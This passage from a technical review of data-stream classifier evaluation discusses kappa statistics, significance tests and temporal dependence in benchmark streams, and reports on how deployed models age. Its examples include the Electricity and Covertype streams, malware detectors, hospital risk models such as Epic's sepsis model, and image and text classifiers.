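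κ_per also loses the benefit that κ has for rare classes. In the earlier voting example, if the labels are independent, p_per is 0.82. The seven trees that never predict the rare class then have a κ_per of 0.44 each, and the three better ones 0.61. The seven win by 3.1 to 1.8, as they do with accuracy. For a stream with both rare classes and temporal dependence, the lower of κ_m and κ_per would be a better weight.

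### When is one ensemble better than another?

Significance tests are meant to distinguish real differences between methods from luck. In 2015 Bifet and colleagues checked such tests by comparing two random forests built by the same algorithm with different random seeds. At the 5% level, a sound test should find a difference in about 5% of runs.

A prequential run normally produces one model per method, so they trained ten copies of each in parallel. In the cross-validation version, they used each example to test one randomly chosen copy and train the other nine. In the split version, they used it to train one copy and test the other nine. In the bootstrap version, they gave each example a random Poisson weight for each copy and used it to test the copies where the weight was 0. They ran everything 50 times on artificial streams and on the electricity, forest and poker-hand data. To check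 that the tests could also find real differences, they compared classifiers after randomly changing 5% or 10% of the predictions. The ranges in the table cover all the versions.

| Test | Same algorithm | 5% of predictions changed | 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | 42–80% | 56–94% | 58–95% |
| Sign | 9–12% | 44–83% | 50–89% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 10–19% | 51–84% | 55–91% |

McNemar's test found a significant difference between two copies of the same algorithm in 42% to 80% of runs. The test counts the examples that only the first classifier gets right (a) and those that only the second gets right (b), and the difference is significant if (a − b)²/(a + b) exceeds 3.84. On a stream of a million examples where a + b is 40,000, a gap of 392 between a and b is enough, which is 0.04 percentage points of accuracy. Two forests with different seeds will often differ by that much. The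 test correctly detects a difference between the two models, but the question was whether the algorithms differ.

The sign test counts how many of the ten copies of one method beat their counterparts, and the Wilcoxon test also considers by how much. Both still found differences too often. The sign test did so because Bifet and colleagues required only 8 wins out of 10, and two equal methods produce a result at least that lopsided 10.9% of the time. Requiring 9 wins would lower this to 2.1%. The Wilcoxon test probably did so because the copies share data, so their results are not independent. Most of the missed differences occurred in the split version, where each copy trained on only a tenth of the stream.

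Cano and Krawczyk avoided McNemar's problem by using the Wilcoxon test with each stream as one trial. However, they made 15 comparisons, so the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0033. Of the four strongest competitors on the ordinary streams, only the adaptive random forest differs significantly from KUE after this correction.

The streams are not independent trials either, because many are variants of one another. Cano and Krawczyk compare the accuracy of KUE and OBAD and count 25 wins, 15 losses and 20 ties for KUE, where a tie is a difference of at most 0.05 percentage points. A sign test on those counts gives p = 0.15. Thirteen of the 60 streams come from the Agrawal generator, and KUE won on 12 of these and tied on one. On the remaining 47 streams it won 13 times and lost 15 times.

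## What recorded streams show about kappa and drift detectors

Nobody knows exactly when the data in a recorded stream changed, and neighbouring labels often depend on one another. When researchers generate a stream, they choose when the data change, and the examples are usually independent. Much of what researchers have learned about kappa and drift detectors on real data comes from three recorded streams: tweets, Australian electricity prices and a map of forest plots.

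### Tweets and the windowed kappa

Bifet and Frank proposed windowed κ while classifying tweets as positive or negative. Because labeling millions of tweets by hand was impractical, they used the emoticons as labels and deleted them from the text before training. They tested three learners on the remaining words: multinomial naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in each class; a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a weight for each word as examples arrive; and a Hoeffding tree.

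Their more natural stream came from the Edinburgh corpus, a sample of Twitter's live feed from November 2009 to February 2010. The stream had 1,813,705 positive and 324,917 negative tweets, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would be right 84.8% of the time. In the table, accuracy and κ are the published figures, and the other columns are calculated from them and the class counts.

| Classifier | Accuracy | κ | κ_m | Negative tweets found | Negative marks that are correct |
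|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 86.11% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 35% | 57% |
| SGD | 86.26% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 28% | 60% |
| Hoeffding tree | 84.76% | 0.20 | −0.003 | 19% | 50% |
| Always "positive" | 84.81% | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

The three accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, while κ ranges from 0.20 to 0.36. Bifet and Frank concluded that κ gives a better picture of relative performance, and another of their results supports this. They tested classifiers trained on this corpus on 359 hand-labelled tweets, about half of them negative. Naive Bayes got 73.8% right, SGD 67.4% and the tree 60.7%. κ had ranked them in the same order, whereas accuracy had put SGD first. The test is small, and the gap between naive Bayes and SGD is only 23 tweets. They also trained SGD on a shuffled copy of the stream for this test. Balanced accuracy would also have given the right order, with 65%,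 62% and 58%.

A κ of 0.20 still overstates how useful the Hoeffding tree is, because the tree makes about 1,000 more errors than always answering "positive". It labels 5.7% of tweets negative, and about half of those labels are wrong, so they don't reduce its total errors. The other two learners make less than 10% fewer errors than always answering "positive".

The second stream came from the website Twitter Sentiment and contained 800,000 tweets of each class. When the classes are equally common, κ equals 2p − 1, where p is accuracy. The published figures for naive Bayes (accuracy 75.05%, κ 0.501) and the tree (accuracy 73.11%, κ 0.462) fit this formula. For SGD, the published accuracy of 82.80% implies a κ of 0.656, but the published κ is 0.626, which is probably a misprint.

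The last 200,000 tweets of this stream are all positive. Bifet and Frank attribute this to how the set was balanced, given that positive emoticons are more common. But if the collectors stopped at 800,000 tweets of each class, the positive tweets would have reached that limit first and the stream would have ended with negative ones, so the order probably has some other cause.

Bifet and Frank took this stretch as evidence for κ, but κ is zero for any classifier that makes a mistake in a window with only one true class. With windows of 1,000 tweets, all but about the first 999 windows of the stretch contain only positive tweets. κ can fall below zero only in those first windows, because that requires at least one negative tweet. After that, accuracy still measures the share of positive tweets that the classifier recognises, while κ is zero whether the classifier makes one mistake or many.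 Counting the negative tweets in each window would have revealed the change just as quickly, without any classifier.

### Electricity prices

The Electricity stream, or Elec2, covers the New South Wales electricity market from May 1996 to December 1998 in 45,312 half-hourly records. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. That average moves slowly, so the price tends to stay on the same side of it. The label changes in 14.7% of records, so a run of identical labels has a mean length of about seven records, or three and a half hours. The autocorrelation of the labels also peaks every 48 records, or once a day.

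In 2013, Bifet and colleagues collected the accuracies that earlier papers had reported for 16 new stream classifiers on the Electricity stream. Only six beat the 85.3% accuracy of the persistent classifier, which always predicts the previous label. A year later, Žliobaitė and colleagues extended the list to 18 classifiers, but still only six beat the persistent classifier. By then, researchers had used the stream in more than 70 experiments.

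Among classifiers tested on the whole Electricity stream, the best had an accuracy of 88.5% (κ_per = 0.22) and the worst 68.9% (κ_per = −1.12). DDM had the highest listed accuracy, 89.6%, but it was tested on only a subset of the data, so that result isn't comparable. Žliobaitė (2013) ran DDM on the whole stream in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* and got an accuracy of 82.7%.

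These surveys compare figures from different set-ups, so the exact count means little. For example, leveraging bagging had an accuracy of 88.6% in Žliobaitė's test but did worse than the persistent classifier in later experiments by Žliobaitė and colleagues. Descriptions of the data vary from five to eight input features, which may explain part of the difference.

Repeating the last label is a fair baseline for electricity, because the last price is known before the next half-hour begins. It is less fair for other streams, such as the photos of parking spaces examined in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (de Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020). The baseline would be right 99.96% of the time on that stream, but it would need someone to check each space before the next photo, which car parks don't do.

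### Forest plots, and what shuffling removes

Forest Covertype has 581,012 records, each for a 30-by-30-metre cell of forest in Colorado. The task is to predict which of seven types of tree cover grows in the cell. The records have no dates, and their order probably follows the map. Neighbouring cells tend to have the same cover, so repeating the previous record's label is right 95.1% of the time.

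Naive Bayes does much worse. Mayo and Bifet, in *Deferral Classification of Evolving Temporal Dependent Data Streams*, measured its κ_per at −0.82 on Electricity and −6.99 on Covertype, where it made about eight times as many errors as the persistent classifier. They then let naive Bayes repeat the last label whenever its confidence was below a threshold adjusted to minimise past errors. This raised κ_per to −0.008 on Electricity and 0.001 on Covertype, apparently because the classifier was repeating the last label almost every time.

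To isolate the effect of order, Žliobaitė and colleagues tested five classifiers on original and randomly shuffled versions of four datasets: Electricity, Covertype, network intrusions and the ozone records. Shuffling leaves the classes and features unchanged but makes the examples independent. On the original versions of the first three, the trained classifiers had high κ, but the persistent classifier beat all of them, so their κ_per was negative. On shuffled Electricity, the persistent classifier is right only 51% of the time, so it is no longer a strong baseline.

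They also gave the classifiers the previous label, either as an extra feature or through the probability correction described earlier. This greatly improved accuracy on Electricity and Covertype, but only to about the level of the persistent classifier or slightly above. Adding more than two past labels did not improve accuracy further. The other features therefore added little to what these classifiers could predict from the last label alone.

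### Why random alarms raise accuracy

Temporal dependence also undermines the practice of judging a drift detector by the accuracy of a classifier that restarts at every alarm. Žliobaitė showed the problem with a classifier that uses no features. It predicts the most common label since its last restart, and after each example a worthless detector raises an alarm with probability ρ. On Electricity:

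- With ρ = 0, the classifier never restarts. It always predicts the more common class and is right 58% of the time.
- With ρ = 1, it restarts after every example, so it knows only the last label. It has become the persistent classifier and is right 85% of the time.

Between these two extremes, accuracy rises with the number of random alarms. If each label depended only on the one before, predicting the majority of the last three labels would be right about 77% of the time. If labels were independent, random alarms would reduce accuracy, from 58% without alarms to 51% at ρ = 1. Žliobaitė gives 51% for every value of ρ, which is correct only at ρ = 1.

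Žliobaitė and colleagues later turned this into a proposition: as the training set after an alarm shrinks to one example, the accuracy of the majority-class classifier approaches that of the persistent classifier. Suppose the example just before the restart belongs to class i. The expected share of class i among the next n examples is

P(i) + [P(i|i) − P(i)] × (1 − λⁿ) / (n(1 − λ))

where P(i) is the overall share of the class, P(i|i) the probability that it repeats, and λ the persistence of the labels, about 0.70 for Electricity. For the smaller class, with an overall share of 42%, the formula gives 83% for one example, 55% for ten and 47% for thirty. A classifier that restarts often therefore learns mainly which class is common right now. The proof treats the restarted classifier as one that keeps predicting class i, so it is a guide only for short training sets. For long ones it gives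 an accuracy of 51% instead of the majority's 58%.

Their experiment used naive Bayes with the real features. They compared DDM with a version that ignored the data and raised alarms at random, at most once every 30 examples. Each dataset came in three forms:

1. The original stream.
2. A stream with the same sequence of labels, but with the inputs shuffled within each class. This removes any change in p(X|y) and keeps the temporal dependence.
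3. A completely shuffled stream, with neither drift nor dependence.

On the first two forms of both Electricity and Covertype, accuracy rose with the probability of a random alarm. On the third form, accuracy fell because each restart threw away useful data. On the second form of Electricity, DDM raised no alarms, which is correct for the inputs of each class, but it was less accurate than the random detector. The random detector never quite reached the accuracy of the persistent classifier because it had to wait 30 examples between alarms.

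Albert Bifet made the same argument in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He showed that a detector that detects nothing can improve a classifier's accuracy, and he recommended against judging detectors by classifier performance alone. Komorniczak found on artificial streams that accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms even without temporal dependence.

### Naive strategies as a test of the benchmark

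De Almeida and colleagues asked how much of the gain from well-known methods remains when random alarms replace the detector. They tested a single Hoeffding tree that was never reset, reset at random or reset by DDM, and leveraging bagging with 30 trees that were reset by ADWIN or at random. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five recorded streams. Weather is a 50-year record from Nebraska used to predict rain, and Poker is a dataset of card hands.

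| Stream | Last label | Tree, no resets | Tree, random | Tree, DDM | Ensemble, ADWIN | Ensemble, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.3 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Covertype | 95.1 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Weather | 68.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| Airlines | 58.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Poker | 74.5 | 76.1 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 79.6 |

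DDM beat the random resets on four of the five streams, but its lead exceeded half a point only on Electricity, where it only matched a classifier that repeats the last label. The comparison somewhat favours the random resets, because de Almeida and colleagues tried many alarm rates on each stream and kept the best one.

On Weather and Airlines, the best alarm rate for the single tree was zero, and De Almeida and colleagues used the same rates for the ensemble. The "random" ensemble therefore never reset anything on these two streams, yet it was 0.4 and 1.5 points more accurate than the ensemble with ADWIN. They conclude that the gains on Electricity, Weather and Airlines come from having many trees. ADWIN did make a clear difference on Covertype and Poker.

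Such a gain is surprising on Poker, because hands dealt from a shuffled deck are independent and the rules for classifying them do not change. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, traced the effect to the order of the hands in the file. In the original dataset, predicting that each hand has the same label as the previous one is correct 43% of the time, as expected for independent hands. In the version that MOA distributes, someone has reordered the hands, and the same prediction is correct 75% of the time. The ensemble with ADWIN is adapting to this reordering, which nobody has explained.

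De Almeida and colleagues also measured dependence directly with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for independent labels to 1 when one label determines the next. For two classes, V equals λ. V was 0.70 for Electricity, 0.85 for Covertype, 0.38 for Poker, 0.26 for Weather and 0.15 for Airlines. Random resets helped the single tree on the first three streams but not on the last two, as expected if temporal dependence explains the benefit.

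### What a recorded stream leaves unknown

Without a record of the true changes, nobody can count a detector's false alarms or measure its delay. The Electricity stream has one known event, the start of trading between states in May 1997, so a researcher can check whether a detector reacts to it. But an alarm in any other month could be false or mark an unrecorded change.

Noise and poor generalisation can also lower accuracy, as Souza and colleagues point out, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a stream has drifted. A gain in accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove it either, since frequent retraining can raise accuracy without any drift.

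When a frozen classifier does badly on a recorded stream, the cause can be hard to identify. De Almeida and colleagues trained one classifier on the first 10% of each stream and then left it unchanged. On the rest of Electricity, its accuracy was 43.5%, worse than always predicting the more common class. A Hoeffding tree that kept learning and never discarded anything reached 79.2%. The researchers suspect that the drift is mostly virtual, with the tree learning new regions of the feature space as they appear. This is plausible, since the first 10% covers only about three months and the Victorian features were constant until trading began. However, the tree could also have recovered from small or gradual changes in p(y|X), and the data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

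The choice of streams can decide which method wins. Souza and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the field relied on about 15 recorded datasets, while many papers used three or fewer. They then compared DDM and CUSUM, both with naive Bayes, on three sets of three streams:

- On Covertype, gas sensors and ozone, DDM was better.
- On Weather, network intrusions and a survey of internet use in Luxembourg, the two were about equal.
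- On a network of room sensors, Airlines and Poker, CUSUM was better.

There are 560 ways to choose three of the 16 popular datasets. Each stream also contains only one sequence of events, so one run shows only how a method handles changes in that order.

### Streams with known changes

Souza and colleagues responded by recording their own data with a sensor that shines infrared light between two mirrors and registers the flicker when an insect flies through. The main clue to the species is its wingbeat rate, which depends on the temperature. They kept each species in its own container, so the labels are certain. Over about three months, they varied the temperature from 20 to 40 °C and the humidity from 20% to 90%. From around a million recordings of 17 species, they built 11 streams in which they controlled the type and timing of the changes.

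*The Window Dilemma* used two of these insect streams, and its results on them are the reverse of those on Electricity. The table gives the accuracy of naive Bayes in per cent.

| When naive Bayes restarts | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Insects, incremental drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Every 60 examples | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| DDM alarm | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
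| ADWIN alarm | 82.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| *Last label, no model* | *84.8* | *25.0* | *15.9* |

On Electricity, restarting on a fixed schedule beat both detectors by about four points. On the insects, where the last label is of little use for predicting the next, both detectors beat the schedule by 7 to 13 points and the unadapted model by 6 to 10. This is some of the best evidence from recorded data that detectors can do what they were designed for. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because on the stream with abrupt drift, a random forest retrained every 500 examples on the latest 500 reached 69.8% without a detector, and changing the learner in this way gained more than adding a detector did.

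The same paper measured how much stream learners depend on very recent labels. Its adaptive random forest normally learns from each example immediately. When it could learn only in batches of 50, its accuracy on Electricity fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, below the accuracy of predicting the last label again, while on Weather it fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%. Dependence on recent labels doesn't explain every loss, since the forest also lost 10 points on a stream of 1,600 typing records where the last label is almost useless. That stream is so short that a slow start has a large effect on overall accuracy.

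Mean κ in these experiments has the weakness that Žliobaitė and colleagues described. Predicting that each label will repeat the last one, without looking at any features, gave a κ of 0.69 on Electricity, the same as one of the two online forests. On Covertype it gave 0.86, the highest of any method in the comparison, so choosing a model by κ alone would select this rule.

Souza and colleagues call κ_per palliative because it treats a symptom of badly chosen datasets. They also consider it unsuitable for methods that adapt without labels, since its baseline needs every label immediately. The second objection is strong when labels are unavailable. The first is weaker, because many sensors and markets produce dependent labels, and a benchmark without them would leave out a common kind of stream.

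*Tenet* (Ziffer, Giannini and Della Valle, 2024) took the opposite approach. Its generator deliberately adds temporal dependence to existing artificial streams, so the experimenter knows that it is there. Its baseline, cLSTM, is a continuously learning version of the long short-term memory network, a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs. On streams with temporal dependence, cLSTM consistently outperformed the leading stream classifiers. This is partly expected because most of those classifiers treat each example separately.

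## How deployed models have held up over time

Most stream experiments test models that keep learning, but teams often train a model once and leave it running for months or years. To measure how the performance of such models changes, researchers train them on data from one period and test them on data from later periods. The measured losses in performance range from almost nothing over ten years to most of a detector's recall over three years.

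### Malware detectors

Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (none from 2015) for *LAMDA* (2025). They trained four standard malware detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014 and did not update them afterwards. The table shows results for the most accurate one, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Its first row uses apps from the last month of each training year, which were held out from training. The researchers published only the mean and standard deviation over 2016 and 2017, but these and the class counts are enough to estimate each year's figures.

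| Test apps | Malware share | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "benign" | κ | κ_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out, 2013–14 | 45% | 98% | 98% | 55% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2016 | 41% | 80% | 90% | 59% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 2017 | 22% | 19% | 82% | 78% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In 2017, a detector that never flagged anything would have been almost as accurate as this one, which had an accuracy of 82%. κ and κ_m indicate its poor performance better than accuracy does, and its recall supports that assessment.

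Some of the fall in κ comes from the class mix, which the researchers largely set themselves. They aimed for 50,000 apps of each class per year but could not find enough malware in 2017. If malware had been 10% of the apps throughout, a share that other researchers recommend as realistic, the observed recall and false-alarm rates would still have produced a fall in κ from 0.87 to 0.26, while accuracy would have fallen only from 97% to 91%.

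From 2018 to 2025, the four detectors found on average 30% to 36% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the benign apps. These averages include 2025, for which the dataset contains only 23 malicious apps and 44,640 benign ones. With so few malicious apps, accuracy, κ and κ_m are not usable measures of ageing for that year. A detector with LightGBM's average recall and false-alarm rate would have an accuracy of 98.7%, a κ of 0.03 and a κ_m of about −25.

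Changed labels explain very little of the loss. Haque and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus engines, and counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it. Engines can change their results over time, and at a later check 5.2% of the malware from 2017 was relabeled benign. Even if the detector had classified all of those apps as benign, correcting the labels would raise its recall for 2017 by only about one percentage point.

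New kinds of malware are a better explanation, but an incomplete one. The share of malicious apps without known relatives rose from 5% in 2014 to 13% in 2016 and 42% in 2017. It kept rising, to 84% in 2021, yet the detectors' F1 scores recovered between 2019 and 2022. The data also do not show whether the drift was real or virtual, because the malware of 2017 could have had the same features (such as the permissions an app requests) as harmless apps of 2014, or combinations of features that were absent then.

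Retraining helped, provided the old data stayed in the training set. Haque and colleagues updated a neural network every year and averaged its F1 over all the years in the dataset. After the 2024 update, a network updated on only the new year's data each time scored 83%, and one retrained on all the data so far scored 88%. After the 2025 update, the network updated on only new data fell to 73%, probably because the 2025 data contained almost no malware, while the one retrained on all the data scored 89%.

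#### How much depends on the dataset

The 2019 TESSERACT framework set rules for testing malware detectors. Training apps must be older than test apps, malicious and benign apps must come from the same period, and malware should make up a realistic share of the test set. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two datasets that follow these rules and cover 2014 to 2018, APIGraph and Transcendent. They trained five detectors on one year at a time and tested them on the next. The table gives the average F1 over the test year for Drebin and MalScan.

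| Trained / tested | Drebin, APIGraph | Drebin, Transcendent | MalScan, APIGraph | MalScan, Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 / 2015 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 2015 / 2016 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 2016 / 2017 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 2017 / 2018 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

MalScan on Transcendent looks useless or good depending on which year researchers choose. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits.

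Much of the gap between the datasets probably comes from where their apps originated. Almost all of APIGraph's benign apps come from Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, a malware collection, so a detector can do well by recognising the source. The researchers tested this by taking benign apps from one group of markets and malware from another. The best of the five detectors, HCC, had an F1 of 0.94 when the test apps came from the same sources as the training apps and 0.08 when the two sources were swapped. Even with both classes from the same source, HCC scored 0.81 when trained and tested on Google Play and 0.26 when trained there and tested on other markets. Changing markets lowered F1 more than most of the one-year gaps in the table did.

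A strict labelling threshold can make a malware detector seem to age more slowly, because it leaves out malware that is hard to recognise. The APIGraph dataset labels an app as malware only if 15 antivirus engines agree. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt it with a threshold of two engines, which lets in more doubtful cases, the HCC detector's average F1 over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

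### Clinical risk models

Hospital models have often kept their ability to rank patients while their predicted probabilities became wrong. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC does not change if every prediction is too high, as long as the order stays the same.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed one that predicts admissions from emergency triage, trained on data from 2016 and 2017. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a 2016 model that predicts severe tooth loss from health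 surveys. The table shows how each model performed without retraining.

| Model | Period | AUC | Predicted against actual numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's admissions | 2019 → 2024 | 0.852 → 0.799 | Error in daily beds 2.7 → 10.6 |
| Triage admissions | 2016–17 → average of 2018–23 | 0.860 → 0.875 | Error in daily beds 0.04 → 7.4 |
| Severe tooth loss | 2016 → 2024 | 0.864 → 0.850 | Actual cases per predicted case 1.01 → 0.79 |

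The triage model most clearly shows the risk of relying on one score. Its AUC rose and its accuracy went from 81.4% to 83.0%, while its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need became far worse. None of the three studies reports a confusion matrix for both periods, so κ cannot be compared between them. Even if it could be, κ is computed from yes/no decisions, so it could miss the same fault if most patients stayed on the correct side of the threshold.

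Weekly retraining largely solved the problem for the children's model. In 2024 its AUC was 0.838 and its error in daily beds was 1.8. Over the whole period, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care units in Silesia, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the relative weights of the predictors stay correct, so re-estimating the baseline risk repairs the model. In structural drift, the weights themselves change and the model has to be refitted. Between 2010 and 2020, 15 of the 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. Because the changes in the weights partly cancelled out, the model as a whole showed only level drift. It ranked patients as well as before but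 overpredicted deaths in the last fifth of the period.

Pure class-prior drift produces level drift, because by Bayes' rule a change in p(y) multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Better treatment that lowers every patient's odds of dying by the same factor is real drift, but it would look identical in the model's calibration and need the same repair.

Some models lose little performance as their training data gets older. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports on models for Hong Kong's public hospitals, each trained on a single year between 2008 and 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The best model, with an AUC of 0.881, was trained on 2013 data.

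A model's AUC can also fall because the group of patients is different. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports that a model for predicting deaths after surgery did slightly worse in live use than in its original test. The original data included outpatients, who seldom die, whereas the live version scored inpatients. Removing these easy cases lowers the AUC even if nothing has changed over time.

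#### A sepsis model in live use

The best record of a commercial model in use concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a hospital record software company, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a second in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second model across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting the day each system switched it on. They set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases at each site. The accuracy and both kappas in the table are calculated from the published rates.

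| Site | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision | Accuracy | κ | κ_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 82% | 0.16 | −3.4 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 86% | 0.30 | −1.1 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 92% | 0.33 | −1.1 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 95% | 0.29 | −1.7 |

MetroHealth has the best AUC and accuracy, but its κ is level with Oregon's because sepsis is so rare among its patients that even a few false alarms per hundred patients outnumber the true ones. κ_m is negative everywhere because most alerts are false, but that is a weak reason to switch off a sepsis alarm, just as it is for a fraud filter.

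Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. In live use the AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the internal figures were close to the lowest results and too low for the others. Each site had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, which may have improved the results. The observation periods lasted only 2 to 18 months, so the results show how well the model moved from laboratory to hospital more than how well it aged.

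The old model, which ran silently alongside the new one, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Earlier external tests had found it weak, and Wong and colleagues suggest it had design faults, such as using antibiotic orders as a predictor. The model's age is therefore probably not the main reason for its low scores.

The reported recall also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a completed blood count, whom the researchers excluded on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the model's recall there to 42%.

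### Photographs, reviews and forum questions

Image and text classifiers can be tested over longer periods because old photographs and documents are dated. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained 21 kinds of model to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. They trained each model on all portraits up to a certain year, then compared its accuracy on held-out portraits from the last training period with its average accuracy on later portraits.

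The accuracy of a convolutional network, which combines small local patterns in an image, fell from 92.8% to about 79%. The simplest network, which ignores the layout of the image, fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. The two classes are about equally common, so κ and κ_m are nearly equal. Both fell from about 0.86 to 0.58 for the convolutional network and from 0.39 to 0.25 for the simplest one. The researchers found that the more accurate networks focused on details such as the eyes, and they argue that such sharp cues are specific to a period and become less useful after it.

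On scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC from a starting level of around 97% to 98%. This is probably too optimistic, because all of them used representations from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. A classifier "trained up to 2005" could therefore draw on vocabulary from the following 14 years, which would not have been available to a real 2005 classifier.

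The fastest decline was in a classifier of Stack Exchange questions, described in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026). Its AUC fell from 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks without retraining. An AUC under 0.5 means the ranking is worse than random, so either some signals must have reversed their meaning or the new questions must come from areas where the model was always wrong. The researchers switched to retraining every quarter on all the data so far.

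In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to predict drift and adjust the model in advance, which would take fewer resources than updating it afterward. They tested several methods that average a model's past versions or extend the trend in its parameters. On tasks that included news, scientific papers, satellite images and the yearbook portraits, no method consistently beat the simplest option of using the latest version unchanged.

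### Old models or harder data?

A score can also fall from year to year because the later data are harder. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods, and the F1 of the frozen detector fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The researchers also trained a detector on each of the later periods and tested it on all four. All of these detectors did worse on the fourth period than on the first, including the one trained on the fourth. Staleness cannot explain this, so the frauds had become either harder to recognise or rarer, which also lowers F1. The gap between the frozen and the retrained detectors, 6% to 10% of F1, is a better estimate of how much ageing lowered the score.

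*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* separates the model's decline from the effect of a changing denial rate. The main score, PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 0.881 in the first month after training and 0.777 over the whole year. PR-AUC depends on the share of claims that are denied, which fell from 45% to 33% between the same windows. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035. New inputs mattered more than time, with a PR-AUC of 0.677 for doctors and other providers who were absent from the training data.

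In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found degradation in 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset, a much larger figure that people often cite for how common ageing is. They combined four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets from hospitals, weather, airlines and finance. The models predicted numbers, such as the next day's temperature, so κ does not apply. For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training on one year of data, testing after a random delay, and dividing the new error by the error at training time.

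The 128 pairs are far from independent, because 15 of the datasets cover airports in one country and 11 cover stocks from one index. The researchers kept only pairs that fitted well at the start, which makes some later decline likely even without drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the 91% as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

Vela and colleagues also found that, on the same dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model did not. They conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain the loss, but this does not follow, because drift may affect only the patterns that one model relies on. The observation does support the weaker claim that a measure of drift in the data alone is a poor trigger for retraining.

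### When the model changes its own labels

Once people act on a model's predictions, the outcomes are no longer an independent check on its accuracy. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the sepsis study, alerts could make the model look either more or less accurate than it was. The definition of sepsis required organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, as shown by doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, and it would then count as correct. An alert could also lead to treatment so early that the patient never met the definition, and it would then count as false.

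Suppose a model raises alerts for 231 of 1,562 patients, as in Oregon. Suppose also that 100 of the patients would develop sepsis, and that the model flags 60 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain in three cases.

| | Alerts change nothing | Early treatment prevents 20 cases | Alerts lead to 30 extra diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| Precision | 26% | 17% | 39% |
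| κ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

In the second column the model has saved patients and its κ has fallen by a third. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which is evidence against effects this large unless they cancelled out. When they counted only predictions made before doctors first showed signs of suspicion, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Neither check can show what would have happened without the alerts. To find out, a hospital would have to withhold alerts for a random share of patients, which few would accept.

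Because the sites ran the old model silently, its predictions did not influence care. But the labels still reflected the new model's alerts, so the comparison may favour the new model.

### What teams monitor

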